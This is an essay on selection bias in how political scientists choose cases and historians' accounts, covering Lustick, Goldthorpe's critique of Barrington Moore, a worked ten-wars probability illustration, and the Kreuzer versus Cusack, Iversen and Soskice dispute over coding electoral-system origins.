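# Selection bias in political scientists' use of diplomatic history

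## How do political scientists use history, and how do historians work differently?

Political scientists who study war and alliance take most of their evidence from diplomatic history, the history of relations between states. Few of them research that history themselves. They rely on the work of historians, and they choose which events to examine and which historians to believe. Either choice can introduce selection bias, the error that arises when someone picks evidence in a way connected with the answer. A theory may look well supported only because the scholar testing it chose wars or books that were likely to support it. Historians and international relations theorists (the political scientists who build general accounts of how states behave) have argued for decades about how much this matters.

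Political scientists find it hard to avoid relying on historians. Suppose a political scientist wants to use three centuries of European alliances to test the claim that weak states join forces against a strong one. The records of what each government thought it was doing are in Vienna, Paris, London, Berlin, Moscow, Madrid and Istanbul, in at least seven languages. A historian may spend a career on ten years of one of those collections, but the political scientist has dozens of alliances to cover, so she reads what historians have written.

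### Borrowing from historians

A primary source is a record made at the time by the people involved, such as a dispatch, a cabinet minute or a treaty. A secondary source is a later account based on primary sources, usually a historian's book or article. Historiography is the whole body of historians' writing on a subject, including their disagreements. For example, some historians hold that Germany wanted war in 1914, and others that its weaker ally, Austria-Hungary, dragged it in. A scholar who takes the second view from a single book has sided with one group of historians, perhaps without knowing that others disagree.

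Political scientists use historians' work in three ways. *Feet of Clay?*, by the political scientist Jørgen Møller (2020), begins with the least troublesome, which is getting ideas for theories. David Stasavage, for instance, drew on the historian Wim Blockmans for the hypothesis that geography seriously hindered political representation in medieval and early modern Europe. It hardly matters at that stage whether Blockmans was right, provided Stasavage then tests the idea on other evidence. The other two uses are riskier because the historian's account is itself the evidence. A scholar may code a dataset from historians' books and run statistics on it, or may write case narratives from them, following one episode closely or comparing several.

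Coding means turning a historical account into a category or number that can be compared across cases, and it can lose much of the account's detail. In early November 1805, for example, Prussia promised Russia that it would join the coalition against Napoleon if he refused Prussia's terms. In mid-December, after Napoleon had won at Austerlitz, Prussia signed an alliance with him under which it would receive Hanover. A dataset with one row for Prussia in 1805 needs a single entry. A coder could make a case for "opposed France", "joined France" or "stayed out", and the choice may depend on which historian the coder read.

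Historians also change their minds. *The Problem of History Revisited*, a later post by Møller on the blog Broadstreet, uses feudalism as an example. Scholars once described ancient China as feudal in much the way medieval Europe was. They later rejected the label for China, then for Europe too, and then gradually began using it again for medieval Europe, with a careful definition. A yes-or-no variable for feudalism would therefore have had different values depending on the decade in which the coder read the scholarship.

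Møller asks only that a political scientist's account of the past be acceptable to people who know the historical literature, at least to the extent that correcting its mistakes would not make the argument fail. This modest standard does not require political scientists to find out what really happened before writing. However, the editors and reviewers of political science journals are badly placed to enforce it because they seldom know that literature.

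### Two places where the choice can go wrong

Selection bias can occur in historical work even when no one invents or misquotes anything. The reviews framed beside a restaurant's door may all be honest and accurate, but they are a poor guide to the food because the owner chose which ones to frame.

Selection bias can arise in two separate decisions. *Case selection* is the choice of which events, states or periods to study, and *source selection* is the choice of which historians' accounts to rely on for a given case. A scholar could include every European alliance since 1700 and still rely on historians of a single school for all of them, a bias that adding more cases would not fix. Another could read everything written about three wars and weigh each dispute fairly, but have chosen those wars because they fit the theory, which further reading would not fix.

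Scholars also choose where a case begins. If two countries have been provoking each other for years, a study that opens with one side's ultimatum will tend to find that side at fault, and a study that opens six months earlier may find the other at fault. Robert Jervis (2010), in *International Politics and Diplomatic History*, compares this to asking squabbling siblings who started it. He offers no solution beyond being aware of the problem.

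The dispute centres on balance-of-power theory, which claims that states tend to combine or arm against any state that threatens to dominate them. A dominant state is called a hegemon. Opposing the strongest or most threatening state is *balancing*, and joining it is *bandwagoning*. In 1979 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form, in which states balance because there is no world government to protect them and they have to look after themselves. Waltz's theory and its descendants are called neorealism. Almost all the evidence for it is historical, most famously the coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany, and the historian Paul Schroeder has argued that neorealists misread much of that record.

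### What each discipline wants from the past

Jervis, a political scientist and the author of an essay subtitled "Fruitful Differences", thinks both disciplines want to explain international history. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected that political scientists want to develop and test theories, not explain events. Jervis partly agrees, replying that a theory should be economical and general but should also shed some light on what happened.

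Political scientists have more licence than historians to do some injustice to individual cases. Jervis writes that they may not torture the facts, but "we can rough them up a bit", so long as they know they are doing it and point readers to the other interpretations. His example is 1914. Even if Germany did seek the war, he says, a theorist can use the account in which Austria-Hungary dragged Germany in to illustrate how a strong state can come to depend on a weak one.

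That is a reasonable way to get ideas, the first of the uses above, but it cannot count as a test. If the story about Austria-Hungary is false, then 1914 is no evidence for the mechanism, however neatly it illustrates it. Problems start when an example first used as an illustration is cited years later as a confirming case.

Historians mostly explain an event through what came before it, while political scientists mostly explain it by comparison. Following a logic that goes back to John Stuart Mill, political scientists look for cases that are alike except in one respect and see whether the outcome differs. The method requires the cases to be independent of one another, and Jervis concedes to the historians that they often are not. A government may stand firm in one crisis because of what it learned, rightly or wrongly, from the previous one. Counting the two crises as separate trials of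 the theory would then overstate the evidence.

As Møller reports, the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis calls the social scientist's models reductionist and the historian's approach ecological in *The Landscape of History* (2002). A reductionist looks for the few variables that explain most of the outcome. An ecological explanation treats the parts of a situation as interdependent, so that removing one distorts the whole, and historians, in Gaddis's phrase, "gleefully proliferate variables". To explain Prussia's choice in 1805, a reductionist would ask whether the size of the French threat predicts it. A historian would also consider the king's indecision, the lure of Hanover, and the envoy Haugwitz, who still had not pressed Prussia's terms on Napoleon when news of Austerlitz arrived. Neither approach is mistaken, but the reductionist relies on work the historian has already done and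 has to discard most of it.

Historians and theorists debated many of these issues in 1997, when the journal *International Security* ran a symposium on history and theory to which Gaddis and Schroeder both contributed. The titles reflect a range of attitudes, from "Brothers under the Skin", by Stephen Haber, David Kennedy and Stephen Krasner, to "The Wonderland of the Political Scientist", by the historian Edward Ingram. The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman later edited a volume of such exchanges, *Bridges and Boundaries* (2001). In it Jervis and Schroeder argue about moral judgement, which historians are generally more willing to pass on the people they study.

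### The theorists' case

Political scientists have two good replies to the charge that they borrow carelessly from historians. The first is that some historical questions cannot be answered from a single case. Jervis gives the example of George W. Bush's foreign policy. Admirers traced it to a special American devotion to liberty, and critics to American capitalism or a sick political culture. Both camps claimed that something peculiar to the United States caused the behaviour, but neither could know that without looking at how other great powers had behaved in similar circumstances. Jervis suspects that most would have done much the same.

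Jervis's other example is Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb in 1945. Historians have debated it for decades by studying what Truman said, heard and believed, especially whether he wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union. Jervis would start with the generalization that states in a total war use every weapon they have unless something pressing stops them. He knows of no country that had a new weapon of enormous power that might end a war on good terms and declined to use it. If there are none, almost any leader would have dropped the bomb, and Truman's decision is no longer a puzzle. Truman may still have wanted to frighten Stalin, but that motive isn't needed to explain his decision.

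Jervis makes a strong case that much of the heat in the historians' debate over the atomic bomb comes from an unspoken claim that the United States would not have used it if Truman had not had the Soviet Union in mind, or if Roosevelt had still been alive. That claim is about how leaders in general behave, so reading Truman's diary more closely will not settle it.

The argument is weaker when applied to the bomb itself, because of how its cases were selected. Jervis's generalization covers all weapons in all total wars, and he names two exceptions. Hitler did not use nerve gas, because he wrongly believed that the Allies had it too, and the United States did not use gas against Japan at the end of the war, which Jervis finds harder to explain. His question about refusals covers only new weapons of enormous power that might end a war on good terms, and he knows of no exceptions among these.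 But there can hardly be many such cases, and he does not list the ones he considered, so readers cannot judge how much his "I cannot think of any" shows.

The theorists' second reply is that historians also have theories but tend not to state them. Jervis says nobody can explain why a state acted as it did without some idea of how states normally act. Møller adds that historians sometimes use concepts that social scientists gave up long ago. He still recommends historians' work over that of other social scientists as evidence, because a historian is less likely to have gathered the facts to prove one general claim. Marxist historians and historians of the French *Annales* school, who emphasize slow social and economic change over high politics, start their research with different expectations and write different histories. A political scientist who uses either group's work also takes on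 some of its expectations.

### Goldthorpe and the sweetshop

The sociologist John Goldthorpe sharply criticized social scientists' reliance on historians' work in *The uses of history in sociology*, a 1991 article that began as a public lecture. His target was "grand historical sociology", the big comparative books on revolution, capitalism and the state by Barrington Moore, Theda Skocpol, Immanuel Wallerstein, Perry Anderson and Michael Mann. These books are not about alliances, but they draw on published histories in the same way as political science studies that cover three centuries.

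Goldthorpe, who had trained as a historian, started from a definition of a historical fact he had learned as a student, "an inference from the relics". Relics are the physical remains of the past, the most important being written documents. They are finite, and nobody can know how well they represent what has been lost. Goldthorpe did not think sociologists should therefore avoid history. He admired Gordon Marshall's study of whether Calvinism had encouraged capitalism in Scotland between about 1560 and 1707, for which Marshall found new sources and made ingenious use of known ones. But Marshall admitted that records showing how seventeenth-century Scottish businessmen thought about work and money might not exist.

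Goldthorpe insists that sociologists and historians differ in their evidence. Sociologists can create new evidence, for instance with a survey, while historians must work with what is left. He also mentions an older view, in which historians describe unique events and sociologists generalize, but keeps it only as a difference of emphasis. *Sociology and Historical Explanation* (1997) somewhat overstates his position by presenting him as a believer in a strict division of labour along those lines.

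Scholars who write grand comparisons take their facts from secondary sources. One of Goldthorpe's two criticisms of this practice is that the link between claim and evidence is tenuous. He checked the sources Moore cites for saying there is little reason to doubt that commercially minded landowners were a main force against the King in the English Civil War. Those works, chiefly by R. H. Tawney, contain remarkably little that bears directly on the link between landowners' economic position and their political allegiance. They offer inferences from patchy records, which the historians who wrote them knew were often speculative.

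Goldthorpe's other charge is arbitrariness, which is a problem of source selection. When historians disagree and the documents that would settle the matter have not survived, a borrower has no clear basis for choosing whom to follow. Goldthorpe says that by the time Moore was writing, English historians were already moving away from the account Moore chose. Some gave other groups the leading role, and some doubted that economic interest had much to do with which side people took. But Moore's overall argument needed England to have had a successful "bourgeois revolution", and the older account supplied one. He praised the books that agreed with him as excellent and dismissed others as "conservative historiography".

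Skocpol had defended relying on secondary sources before Goldthorpe wrote. She argued that there would be almost no comparative studies if each had to redo the primary research, and that using good specialist work is no different from re-analysing someone else's survey. Goldthorpe replied that re-analysing a survey means returning to the original data, whereas Moore relied on other people's conclusions. Skocpol had acknowledged that comparative historical sociologists had no agreed rules for using secondary sources. Goldthorpe concluded that, until they did, they were free to "pick-and-mix" from historians' accounts.

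Mann, whom Goldthorpe had criticized, replied in the *British Journal of Sociology* in 1994 with "In Praise of Macro-Sociology". Nicos Mouzelis, whose own work on Balkan and Latin American politics owed a good deal to Moore, also replied there that year. He accepted that history and sociology are distinct disciplines and that doing without primary sources is a disadvantage, but denied that this was a reason to stop doing such work. If Moore got the Civil War wrong, historians and sociologists should say so, and the theory can then be amended or dropped. Mouzelis also argued that Goldthorpe relied on secondary sources himself. Goldthorpe presumably learned that Moore's interpretation was losing ground among historians by reading them, since he reports no work of his own on primary sources. Historians who write on a grand scale, such as Fernand Braudel, depend on secondary sources as much as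 Moore did, and nobody thinks they should stop.

The point about Goldthorpe's own reading is fair, but it does not help Moore much. It shows that everyone outside a given archive depends on the historians who have worked in it, which makes it more important to have some way of choosing among them. Goldthorpe and Mouzelis disagree over whether arbitrary choice is built into the method. Goldthorpe thinks it is, because choosing rationally between two historians requires judging their inferences from the primary sources, and someone writing a grand comparison has no time to do that. Mouzelis thinks it is a lapse of discipline, and that a detached scholar can admit that the evidence does not settle the point and rebuild the theory around the gap. That would avoid the arbitrary choice, but a theory of three routes to the modern world is much weaker if the English route is uncertain.

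Stephen Mennell, whom Goldthorpe taught at Cambridge, was still disputing his views 25 years later. In *History is Not Bunk*, Mennell (2017) argues that a detail a historian found for a biography can become a clue to a much larger process when a sociologist looks at it with a different theory in mind, though he concedes that Goldthorpe "did score some direct hits". One advantage of such evidence is that the biographer had no stake in the sociologist's theory and so no motive to choose facts that suited it. But the historian may also have had little reason to check a fact that was marginal to their own argument.

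Mouzelis had called for self-discipline, not the rules that Skocpol had found missing. In 1996 the political scientist Ian Lustick took up the issue for his own field and treated the choice among historians as a problem of selection bias.

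## What does Lustick say goes wrong when historians' accounts are chosen?

In the early 1990s, political scientists discussed selection bias mostly as a problem in choosing cases. Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba warned about it in their methods book, *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), and the *American Political Science Review* printed responses in 1995, including an article on selection bias by David Collier. Lustick (1996) applied the idea to the choice of historians in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, published in the same journal a year later. He wrote that scholars who use the past to develop theories take their narratives from historians and then code them, and that almost nobody had asked how they should choose the books.

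Lustick had relied on historians' accounts himself. His *Unsettled States, Disputed Lands* (1993) compares Britain's hold on Ireland, France's on Algeria and Israel's on the West Bank and Gaza, and a comparison on that scale has to draw on specialists' work.

### How the argument runs

Lustick starts from the claim that the available accounts of most periods and themes of interest differ. If historians all agreed, it would not matter whose book a political scientist used. Historians do agree on many facts. Nobody disputes that Prussia signed an alliance with Napoleon in December 1805, but historians may well differ on why. Their disagreements are therefore a bigger problem for theories about why states choose sides than for theories about which states fought on which side. The first kind depends on motives, which historians often contest, while the second depends on facts they seldom contest.

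Lustick's next premise is that the unstated theories Jervis also found in historians' work differ from one account to another. These theories determine which facts seem salient enough to include and which explanations seem like common sense. A historian who assumes that ministers respond to foreign threats will devote pages to reports of French troop movements, while one who assumes that they respond to pressures at home will write about taxes and court factions. Readers cannot easily correct for this, because historians rarely list what they thought was not worth mentioning.

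Ludwig Dehio's *The Precarious Balance*, which Lustick cites, is a clear example from diplomatic history. Dehio, a German historian, described four centuries of European politics as a series of bids to dominate the continent, each of which failed when powers on its edges joined the other side. That pattern may be right, but Dehio also used it to decide what to include. A political scientist who uses the book to find out whether states balance against a would-be hegemon will therefore get much of the answer from how Dehio selected his material.

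Lustick also assumes that political scientists are "bound to be more attracted to and convinced by" accounts that match what their theories lead them to expect. Attraction determines which book a scholar picks up and keeps reading, and conviction determines which one she believes when two conflict. She could guard against the first effect by reading widely and still be subject to the second.

"Bound to" is a strong claim about psychology, so it needs support from outside the argument. Some comes from confirmation bias, the general tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. In his post on Broadstreet, Møller admits that this bias has marred much of his own historical work, and that he still finds it hard to follow the rules he recommends to others. One scholar's admission does not establish a general rule, but it is some evidence, because he had nothing to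 gain by making it. He also thinks social scientists run a much higher risk than historians, since they usually study the past to test a particular argument rather than to understand a period.

Convenience would produce much the same effect without any prejudice. A scholar who has to code every state as balancing or bandwagoning will get through a book about alliances and threats quickly. She will struggle to code states from a book about dynastic marriages and disputed inheritances, even if it covers the same decades, and may put it aside. She has then chosen an account that shares her theory's assumptions because it was easier to code.

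Hindsight also contributes to selection bias. *Reading History Forward* describes the habit of reading history backward, in which people who know an outcome select the evidence one-sidedly. A scholar who knows that Prussia eventually joined the coalition that defeated Napoleon is apt to treat its 1805 promise to Russia as its real policy and its alliance with France as a lapse. Historians know the outcome too, so their books may already have this slant before a political scientist chooses among them.

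If these premises hold, the choice of historians partly determines the result of the test. The theorist prefers historians who share her theory's assumptions, codes their narratives and finds that events went as the theory predicts. This can happen without dishonesty. Lustick writes of "unself-conscious" use of historians' books, and the theorist may be sure that she has simply read the best work on the subject. His complaint therefore differs from Goldthorpe's charge that Barrington Moore took the version of the English Civil War that suited his thesis.

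A historian's expectations only partly shape the account. A historian who expects states to balance may still report that one did not if the documents clearly show it. A congenial historian's account is therefore weaker evidence for the theorist than it appears to be, but it is still evidence. How much weaker depends on how much historians disagree and how strongly the theorist favors congenial accounts.

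### The gentry and Home Rule

Lustick cites Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the studies by R. H. Tawney and Mildred Campbell that Moore relied on, and Goldthorpe's criticism of Moore. Moore had considerable choice among accounts because historians disagreed about the English gentry, the landowners below the rank of peer. Tawney argued in 1941 that the gentry had prospered in the century before the Civil War while the aristocracy declined, and most historians accepted this for about a dozen years. In 1948 Lawrence Stone tried to strengthen the case with evidence from public records. Hugh Trevor-Roper exposed serious errors in Stone's reading of the records, and Stone partly retreated in 1952. In 1953 Trevor-Roper attacked Tawney's larger thesis, arguing that the discontented were lesser gentry whose fortunes were falling. J. H. Hexter later criticized both sides.

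By the time Moore's book appeared in 1966, he could choose from at least three positions: that rising gentry made the revolution, that declining gentry made it, and that neither explained it. Historians who held the first two disagreed fiercely, yet both connected political allegiance to economic fortune. A theorist who claimed only that economic grievance or ambition lay behind the war could have cited either, and might have found their agreement on this point reassuring. Moore's claim about commercially minded landowners was more specific, and only something like Tawney's account supported it. The more specific a theory is, the fewer of the available accounts will support it and the more it depends on which one the theorist chooses.

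Another case, closer to Lustick's own research, is William Gladstone's attempt to give Ireland its own legislature. In 1886 Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, put a Home Rule bill to Parliament, which split his party and failed. Historians have long argued over why he did it, and Lustick cites at least half a dozen studies of the episode and the politics around it. A. B. Cooke and John Vincent, in *The Governing Passion* (1974), explain the crisis mainly by the manoeuvres of politicians at Westminster, who were more concerned with one another than with Ireland. Other historians give more weight to Gladstone's convictions about what Ireland was owed.

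Suppose a theorist holds that governments give up territory when their leaders see a domestic advantage in it. She will find Cooke and Vincent hard-headed, and may think a historian naive for taking Gladstone's conscience seriously. A theorist who thinks that ideas about nationhood move governments will probably have the opposite reaction to the same two books. Each can then cite the book she prefers as evidence that the Irish case supports her theory.

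The Home Rule literature shows a further difficulty, which arises before political scientists choose their sources. Dunne wrote *Responses to Gladstonian home rule and land reform* in 1987, soon after the bill's centenary. He noted that centenaries increasingly prompt work by historians and publishers, and that another initiative on Northern Ireland had led to nostalgic speculation in the Irish media about what Gladstone's plan might have achieved. A scholar using a library in the late 1980s would have found a collection that anniversaries and current politics had helped to build. Even a random sample from it would have fairly represented only what historians had written about 1886, not what they could have written.

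### Ten wars, thirty books

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A scholar tests a theory on ten wars, and for each war she relies on one of three accounts. Every account has a one-in-three chance of supporting the theory, independently of the others.

If the researcher picks accounts at random, she should expect support for the theory in about three of the ten wars. If she always picks the account most favorable to the theory, a war counts against it only when all three accounts do. The chance of that is (2/3)³, or about 0.30, so she will report that the theory holds in about seven of the ten wars, even though every citation is accurate.

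| How the scholar chooses among three accounts | Chance that a war supports the theory | Expected number out of ten wars |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Twice as likely to settle on any supporting account as on any opposing one | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| Always the friendliest | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| Always the least friendly | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The last row shows a hostile critic who uses the same histories. He counts a war as support only if all three historians agree that the theory worked, which happens about once in 27 wars. He will probably report that the theory fails in all ten wars, though neither he nor the first scholar has misquoted anyone.

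A conscientious reader can accidentally get the same result as one who always picks the account that best suits the theory, if she checks disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. Suppose she reads one book on a war and moves on if the theory fits. If it doesn't, she suspects that the historian has missed something and tries another book, up to all three. She ends with support in exactly the same 70 per cent of wars, having read on average only about two books on each.

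A statistical test would not catch this. A scholar who chose accounts at random would find support in seven or more of the ten wars only about one time in 50, so a reviewer who assumed she had done so would be impressed by that result. If she instead picks the account of each war most favorable to her theory, she reaches seven or more about two times in three. Heavily studied wars make the problem worse, even though they look like the safest ground for a theory, because they give her more accounts to choose from. With five accounts of each war instead of three, she can expect support in nearly nine wars instead of seven.

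The result depends on two assumptions that are certainly too strong. The first is that the scholar always takes the account friendliest to her theory. Few scholars lean that far, and the milder preference in the table's second row adds only about one war to the total. The second is that the accounts are independent, whereas real historians read one another and work in the same archives. If all three accounts always agreed, her expected total would be 3.3 however she chose. If they agreed completely about five of the wars and were independent on the rest, taking the friendliest account would give her about 5.2. Seven in ten is therefore the worst case under these numbers, not an estimate of how biased published work is. Estimating that would require knowing how often historians of the same event disagree on the point a theory depends on.

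### Studying the historians

Lustick thinks political scientists can use historical sources responsibly without all retraining as archivists, provided they recognize that these sources are historiography. He argues that the patterns within it, "rather than 'History'", have to become the direct object of study, and he sets out four practical strategies for working this way.

In practice, instead of relying on one book for what happened in each war, the scholar in the illustration could record the account in each of the thirty books, along with when its author wrote, which archives he used and which school he belonged to, and then ask why the accounts differ. She might find that historians who share her theory's assumptions support it in most wars and that the others hardly ever do. In that case the books are better evidence about historians than about war. If historians who dislike her assumptions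 support the theory about as often, she has much better evidence for it than ten supporting citations. E. H. Carr gave readers similar advice in *What Is History?* (1961), telling them to study the historian before the facts.

Lustick says this approach also helps to produce historical studies "where observations or cases outnumber variables". Studies of war often have more variables than cases. With three wars and four possible causes, several combinations of causes will fit the outcomes equally well, just as three equations cannot determine four unknowns. King, Keohane and Verba had advised researchers in this position to look for more observations. If each historian's account counts as an observation, a study of ten wars with three accounts of each has thirty observations.

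If a scholar uses three historians' accounts of each of ten wars, the number of cases depends on her question. She has thirty if she wants to know why historians disagree, because she is studying the accounts themselves (though one historian may have copied another), but still only ten if she wants to know why states go to war. If the three accounts of each war always agree, the second and third add nothing to the first. If accounts of the same war were no more alike than accounts of different wars, they would be statistically independent, but they would also carry no information about which war is which.

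Real historiography lies between these extremes, where extra accounts do help. If each of three historians has a 70 per cent chance of being right on some yes-or-no point, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time. The scholar gets a more reliable reading of each war but no additional wars, and ten wars are still too few to test a theory with a dozen variables.

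### If there is no one true history, what is the bias against?

Bias normally means error in some direction from a right answer. A pollster's sample, for example, is biased if it gives a different result from the whole electorate. But Lustick puts "History" in quotation marks and draws on theorists such as Hayden White, who argued in *Metahistory* (1973) that historians shape the past into kinds of plot, such as tragedy or comedy, that the documents do not determine. If every account is a construction, a critic may ask what right answer there is for a selection of favorable accounts to depart from.

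One answer defines bias without reference to the past. The accounts themselves form a population, and a scholar can sample them badly. In the illustration, a third of the thirty books support the theory, but seven of the scholar's ten do. That gap exists whatever happened in the ten wars. This answer fits the proposal to study patterns within historiography, and a charge of biased selection strictly requires nothing more. But a theory of alliances is about what states did, and even a perfectly representative sample of books supports it only if the books are, on the whole, some guide to what states did. A scholar who denies that can still describe historians accurately but has no way to test a theory about states.

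The better answer is that there are facts about the past, but they are hard to know. Møller (2022), in *The Problem of History*, calls history an "often speculative and incomplete" interpretation of times and places that nobody can now know for certain. He points out that much of what people believe about the past comes from narratives written long after the event, outdated research or a single slanted witness. On Broadstreet, he compares this difficulty to the one scientists face with causes, which they cannot observe directly either. Few scientists conclude that causes don't exist. Likewise, an account of 1805 can be wrong about why Prussia changed sides even if the papers that would prove it wrong have burned.

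Historians' freedom has limits. Their choice of plot cannot change the date of the battle of Austerlitz. *Values, Objectivity, and Explanation in Historiography* examines a much harder case, a dispute over the history of the Cold War in Denmark that drew in political parties, national newspapers and the courts. It still concludes that historians can produce accounts that deserve to be called objective. If that is possible where historians' own political values were so obviously at stake, complete relativism about the alliances of 1805 seems excessive.

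The objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, which assumes only that historians' accounts are fallible and differ. It does apply to anyone who uses Lustick's article to claim both that historians merely construct the past and that a rival's theory is wrong about the past.

### Some accounts are better than others

A more practical objection is that choosing between historians who disagree need not involve bias. A scholar who prefers one book because its author worked in the archives and the other's did not has judged well. Treating every account as equal would introduce its own error by giving poor work as much weight as good work.

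The dispute between Christopher Browning and Daniel Goldhagen shows that this can matter a great deal. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) and Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) both ask how willingly ordinary Germans killed Jews during the Holocaust. They used the same archival sources but reached different answers. Goldhagen attributed the willingness to a murderous antisemitism that he found throughout German society. In the unusually large debate that followed, scholars judged Browning's account clearly better. A political scientist who took a position midway between the two books to avoid selection bias would have ended up further from the truth than one who followed Browning. Stone's errors about the aristocracy are a smaller example, since Trevor-Roper could show that Stone had misunderstood the records.

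So the objection is right about cases like this, where historians have debated a question thoroughly and most now agree. A theorist who follows the majority is not picking and choosing among accounts, and one who departs from it should explain why to readers. Lustick's first premise therefore applies to fewer cases, because some of the disagreement among published histories is between sound work and work that other historians have since discredited.

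Choosing the account one judges best does not avoid the bias if theorists find congenial accounts more convincing, because the bias then affects their judgement of quality. Moore also thought the books he relied on were better, and said so. One would expect a scholar misled by her theory to report sincerely that she had chosen the best account. A scholar's reasons for her choice carry weight if they would persuade a specialist who sees no value in the theory, or if she can honestly say she would have chosen the same book had it reached the opposite conclusion.

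That is a reason to prefer tests of quality that don't depend on a book's conclusions. Møller proposed some that journal reviewers can apply without knowing the field, such as whether the work is by historians and whether it is blatantly out of date. The second test would have immediately raised a question about Moore, who cited two works by Tawney from 1912 and 1941. Neither test is a substitute for knowing the subject. Goldhagen's book was four years newer than Browning's, so a reader who went by date would have chosen the wrong one, although a preference for historians over social scientists would have ruled out Goldhagen, a political scientist.

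A theorist also cannot always wait for historians to finish debating a question. Tawney's view of the gentry was accepted for about a dozen years. A political scientist who relied on it in 1950 would have been following the best advice available, but she would have been wrong to report the English case as settled.

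## Does the choice of sources change what a study finds?

Lustick's argument implies that a theorist's results depend in part on which historians she reads. Anyone can test this on a published study by rereading its sources, or reading other historians of the same events, to see whether the result holds up. Scholars have seldom published such checks. When they have, the theorists they criticized have usually replied, and the replies are often as informative as the checks.

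Checking a study's sources can reveal three kinds of problem. The study may get a fact wrong, such as which country a trade figure describes. It may rely on an interpretation that historians have since abandoned, as Moore did in writing about the English gentry. Or it may side with some historians in an unresolved dispute without telling the reader. These problems have different consequences, though critics tend to treat them all as carelessness. An author can correct a wrong fact and run the test again, but replacing an abandoned interpretation may mean rewriting the case. If historians still disagree, there is nothing to correct, and the case cannot yet count for or against the theory.

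### Ninety answers about eighteen countries

Between 1899 and the early 1920s, most of Western Europe switched to proportional representation, which gives each party seats roughly in line with its votes. Britain, the United States and the larger British dominions kept majoritarian elections, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins the seat. In 1999 the political scientist Carles Boix argued that the right made the switch to protect itself. In his account, the older parties changed the rules to avoid a heavy defeat where socialists were growing and the older parties were divided.

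Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007), in *Economic Interests and Origins of Electoral Systems*, argued nearly the reverse. They said that in the countries that switched to proportional representation, employers and workers were already well organized and needed lasting agreements on matters such as training. Each side wanted the other to be securely represented in parliament, because neither would invest in skills if the next government could cancel the agreements.

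To test this, they answered five yes-or-no questions about each of eighteen countries, such as whether employers coordinated and whether rural cooperatives were widespread. They took much of the history from other political scientists, including Kathleen Thelen, Peter Katzenstein and Isabela Mares. For the claim that English towns were not well-organized communities, they also pointed to the novels *Middlemarch* and *North and South*.

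Kreuzer (2010), in *Historical Knowledge and Quantitative Analysis*, went back over the evidence in both studies. He argued that political scientists "often do not read actual historians carefully", and that this can undermine their statistics. Boix's results stood up better than those of Cusack and his co-authors, whose ninety answers included about a dozen that he thought wrong. (He counted thirteen and they counted twelve.)

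| Question | Countries | Kreuzer's change | What the two sides disagreed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread rural cooperatives? | France | No to yes | Whether associations run by landowners count |
| Coordinated employers? | Belgium, Italy, Netherlands, Switzerland | Yes to no | Whether only formal employers' associations count, and in which year |
| Industrial or centralized unions? | Netherlands, Switzerland | Yes to no | Which year counts, and whether regional unions qualify |
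| Large skill-based exports? | Austria, Denmark, Finland | Yes to no | Whether the test is exports or the training of workers |
| Large skill-based exports? | Britain, France | No to yes | The same |

Twelve of the ninety answers change, affecting nine of the eighteen countries. If each yes counts as one point, the changes shift France and the Netherlands by four points relative to each other on a five-point scale.

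Cusack, Iversen and Soskice replied to their critic in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. In *Coevolution of Capitalism and Political Representation* (2010), they accepted one broad criticism, that they had neglected the politicians who choose electoral systems. On the history, they called him "almost completely wrong" and said that eleven of his twelve corrections had no basis. They answered him case by case in *Web Appendix for “Coevolution of Capitalism and Political Representation”* (2010), where they admitted that the changes, if right, would damage both their theory and their statistics. They were unsure only of their answer on Finland.

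Several of the disputes depend on which year a coder uses. Kreuzer based his view of Dutch unions on John Windmuller's *Labor Relations in the Netherlands* (1969), which reports that the three national federations had only about a third of the country's 180,000 union members in 1910. As Cusack and colleagues pointed out, Windmuller immediately adds that the socialist federation had over 80,000 members by 1914 and 160,000 by 1918. The Dutch parties agreed on proportional representation in 1917. Coders reading the same passage could therefore find either scattered unions or a powerful federation, depending on whether they stop at 1910 or 1918.

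The date is a bigger problem for the original answer on Dutch employers. The sociologist Colin Crouch, whom both sides cite, codes their associations as weak in 1914 and records rapid growth by 1925. The central employers' body dates from 1920, three years after the parties settled the electoral question. Cusack and colleagues reply that employers were coordinating just before and during the settlement. That may be so, but it is weaker support than a plain yes suggests, because the central body was founded too late to influence the settlement.

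Other disputes concern what the question means. French farmers' associations grew quickly from the 1890s, and Kreuzer cited Mark Cleary's history of them to change how France was coded on cooperatives. Cusack and colleagues also cited Cleary, for his remark that a small elite of landowners and nobles had led the associations. They had meant cooperatives that peasants ran for themselves. Denmark mainly exported farm produce such as butter, and its industrial exports were low until the 1930s, but Cusack and colleagues kept it as a "skill-based" exporter because its cooperative dairies were technically advanced and it had a strong apprenticeship system. They explained that their criterion was training, not the volume of manufactured exports. A coder who saw only the heading would probably have sided with Kreuzer. Cusack and colleagues' definition may suit their theory better, but outsiders will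 struggle to check a category whose meaning depends on the theory.

Kreuzer seems to have made the clearest factual error in the exchange when he put Austria's export share at 7 per cent, which is the figure for the whole Austro-Hungarian Empire in 1900. For Austria itself, Cusack and colleagues give 22.8 per cent of national income in 1913. Kreuzer also added seven East European countries, and the 2007 result no longer held once he included them. Whether those countries belonged in the test is a question of case selection. His 35 new answers all rested on one 1932 handbook of electoral law. He gave no page numbers for it, and Cusack and colleagues say it contains nothing on the countries' economies.

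All twelve changes hurt the theory, but this is weak evidence of bias. It could have happened because the authors unconsciously resolved doubtful cases in the theory's favour, as Lustick's argument suggests scholars do, or because the checker looked hardest at the answers that supported it. And an answer that already fits the theory can only change for the worse, so if most of the ninety fitted, almost any honest correction would have hurt it. The changes do show how much the result relied on the doubtful answers all being right.

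The reply included a check that went wrong in the opposite direction. Kreuzer had also recorded whether each country's main parties supported the electoral system it ended up with. Cusack and colleagues left out the British Liberals, who had become a minor party, and found that 39 of the remaining 47 entries matched their theory. They then investigated the other eight and concluded that Kreuzer had misclassified all of them. They reported no similar investigation of the 39 matches, apart from the Belgian Liberals, whose entry had first made them suspicious. Rechecking only the disappointing results, as the reader in the ten-wars example did, can only increase the number of matches.

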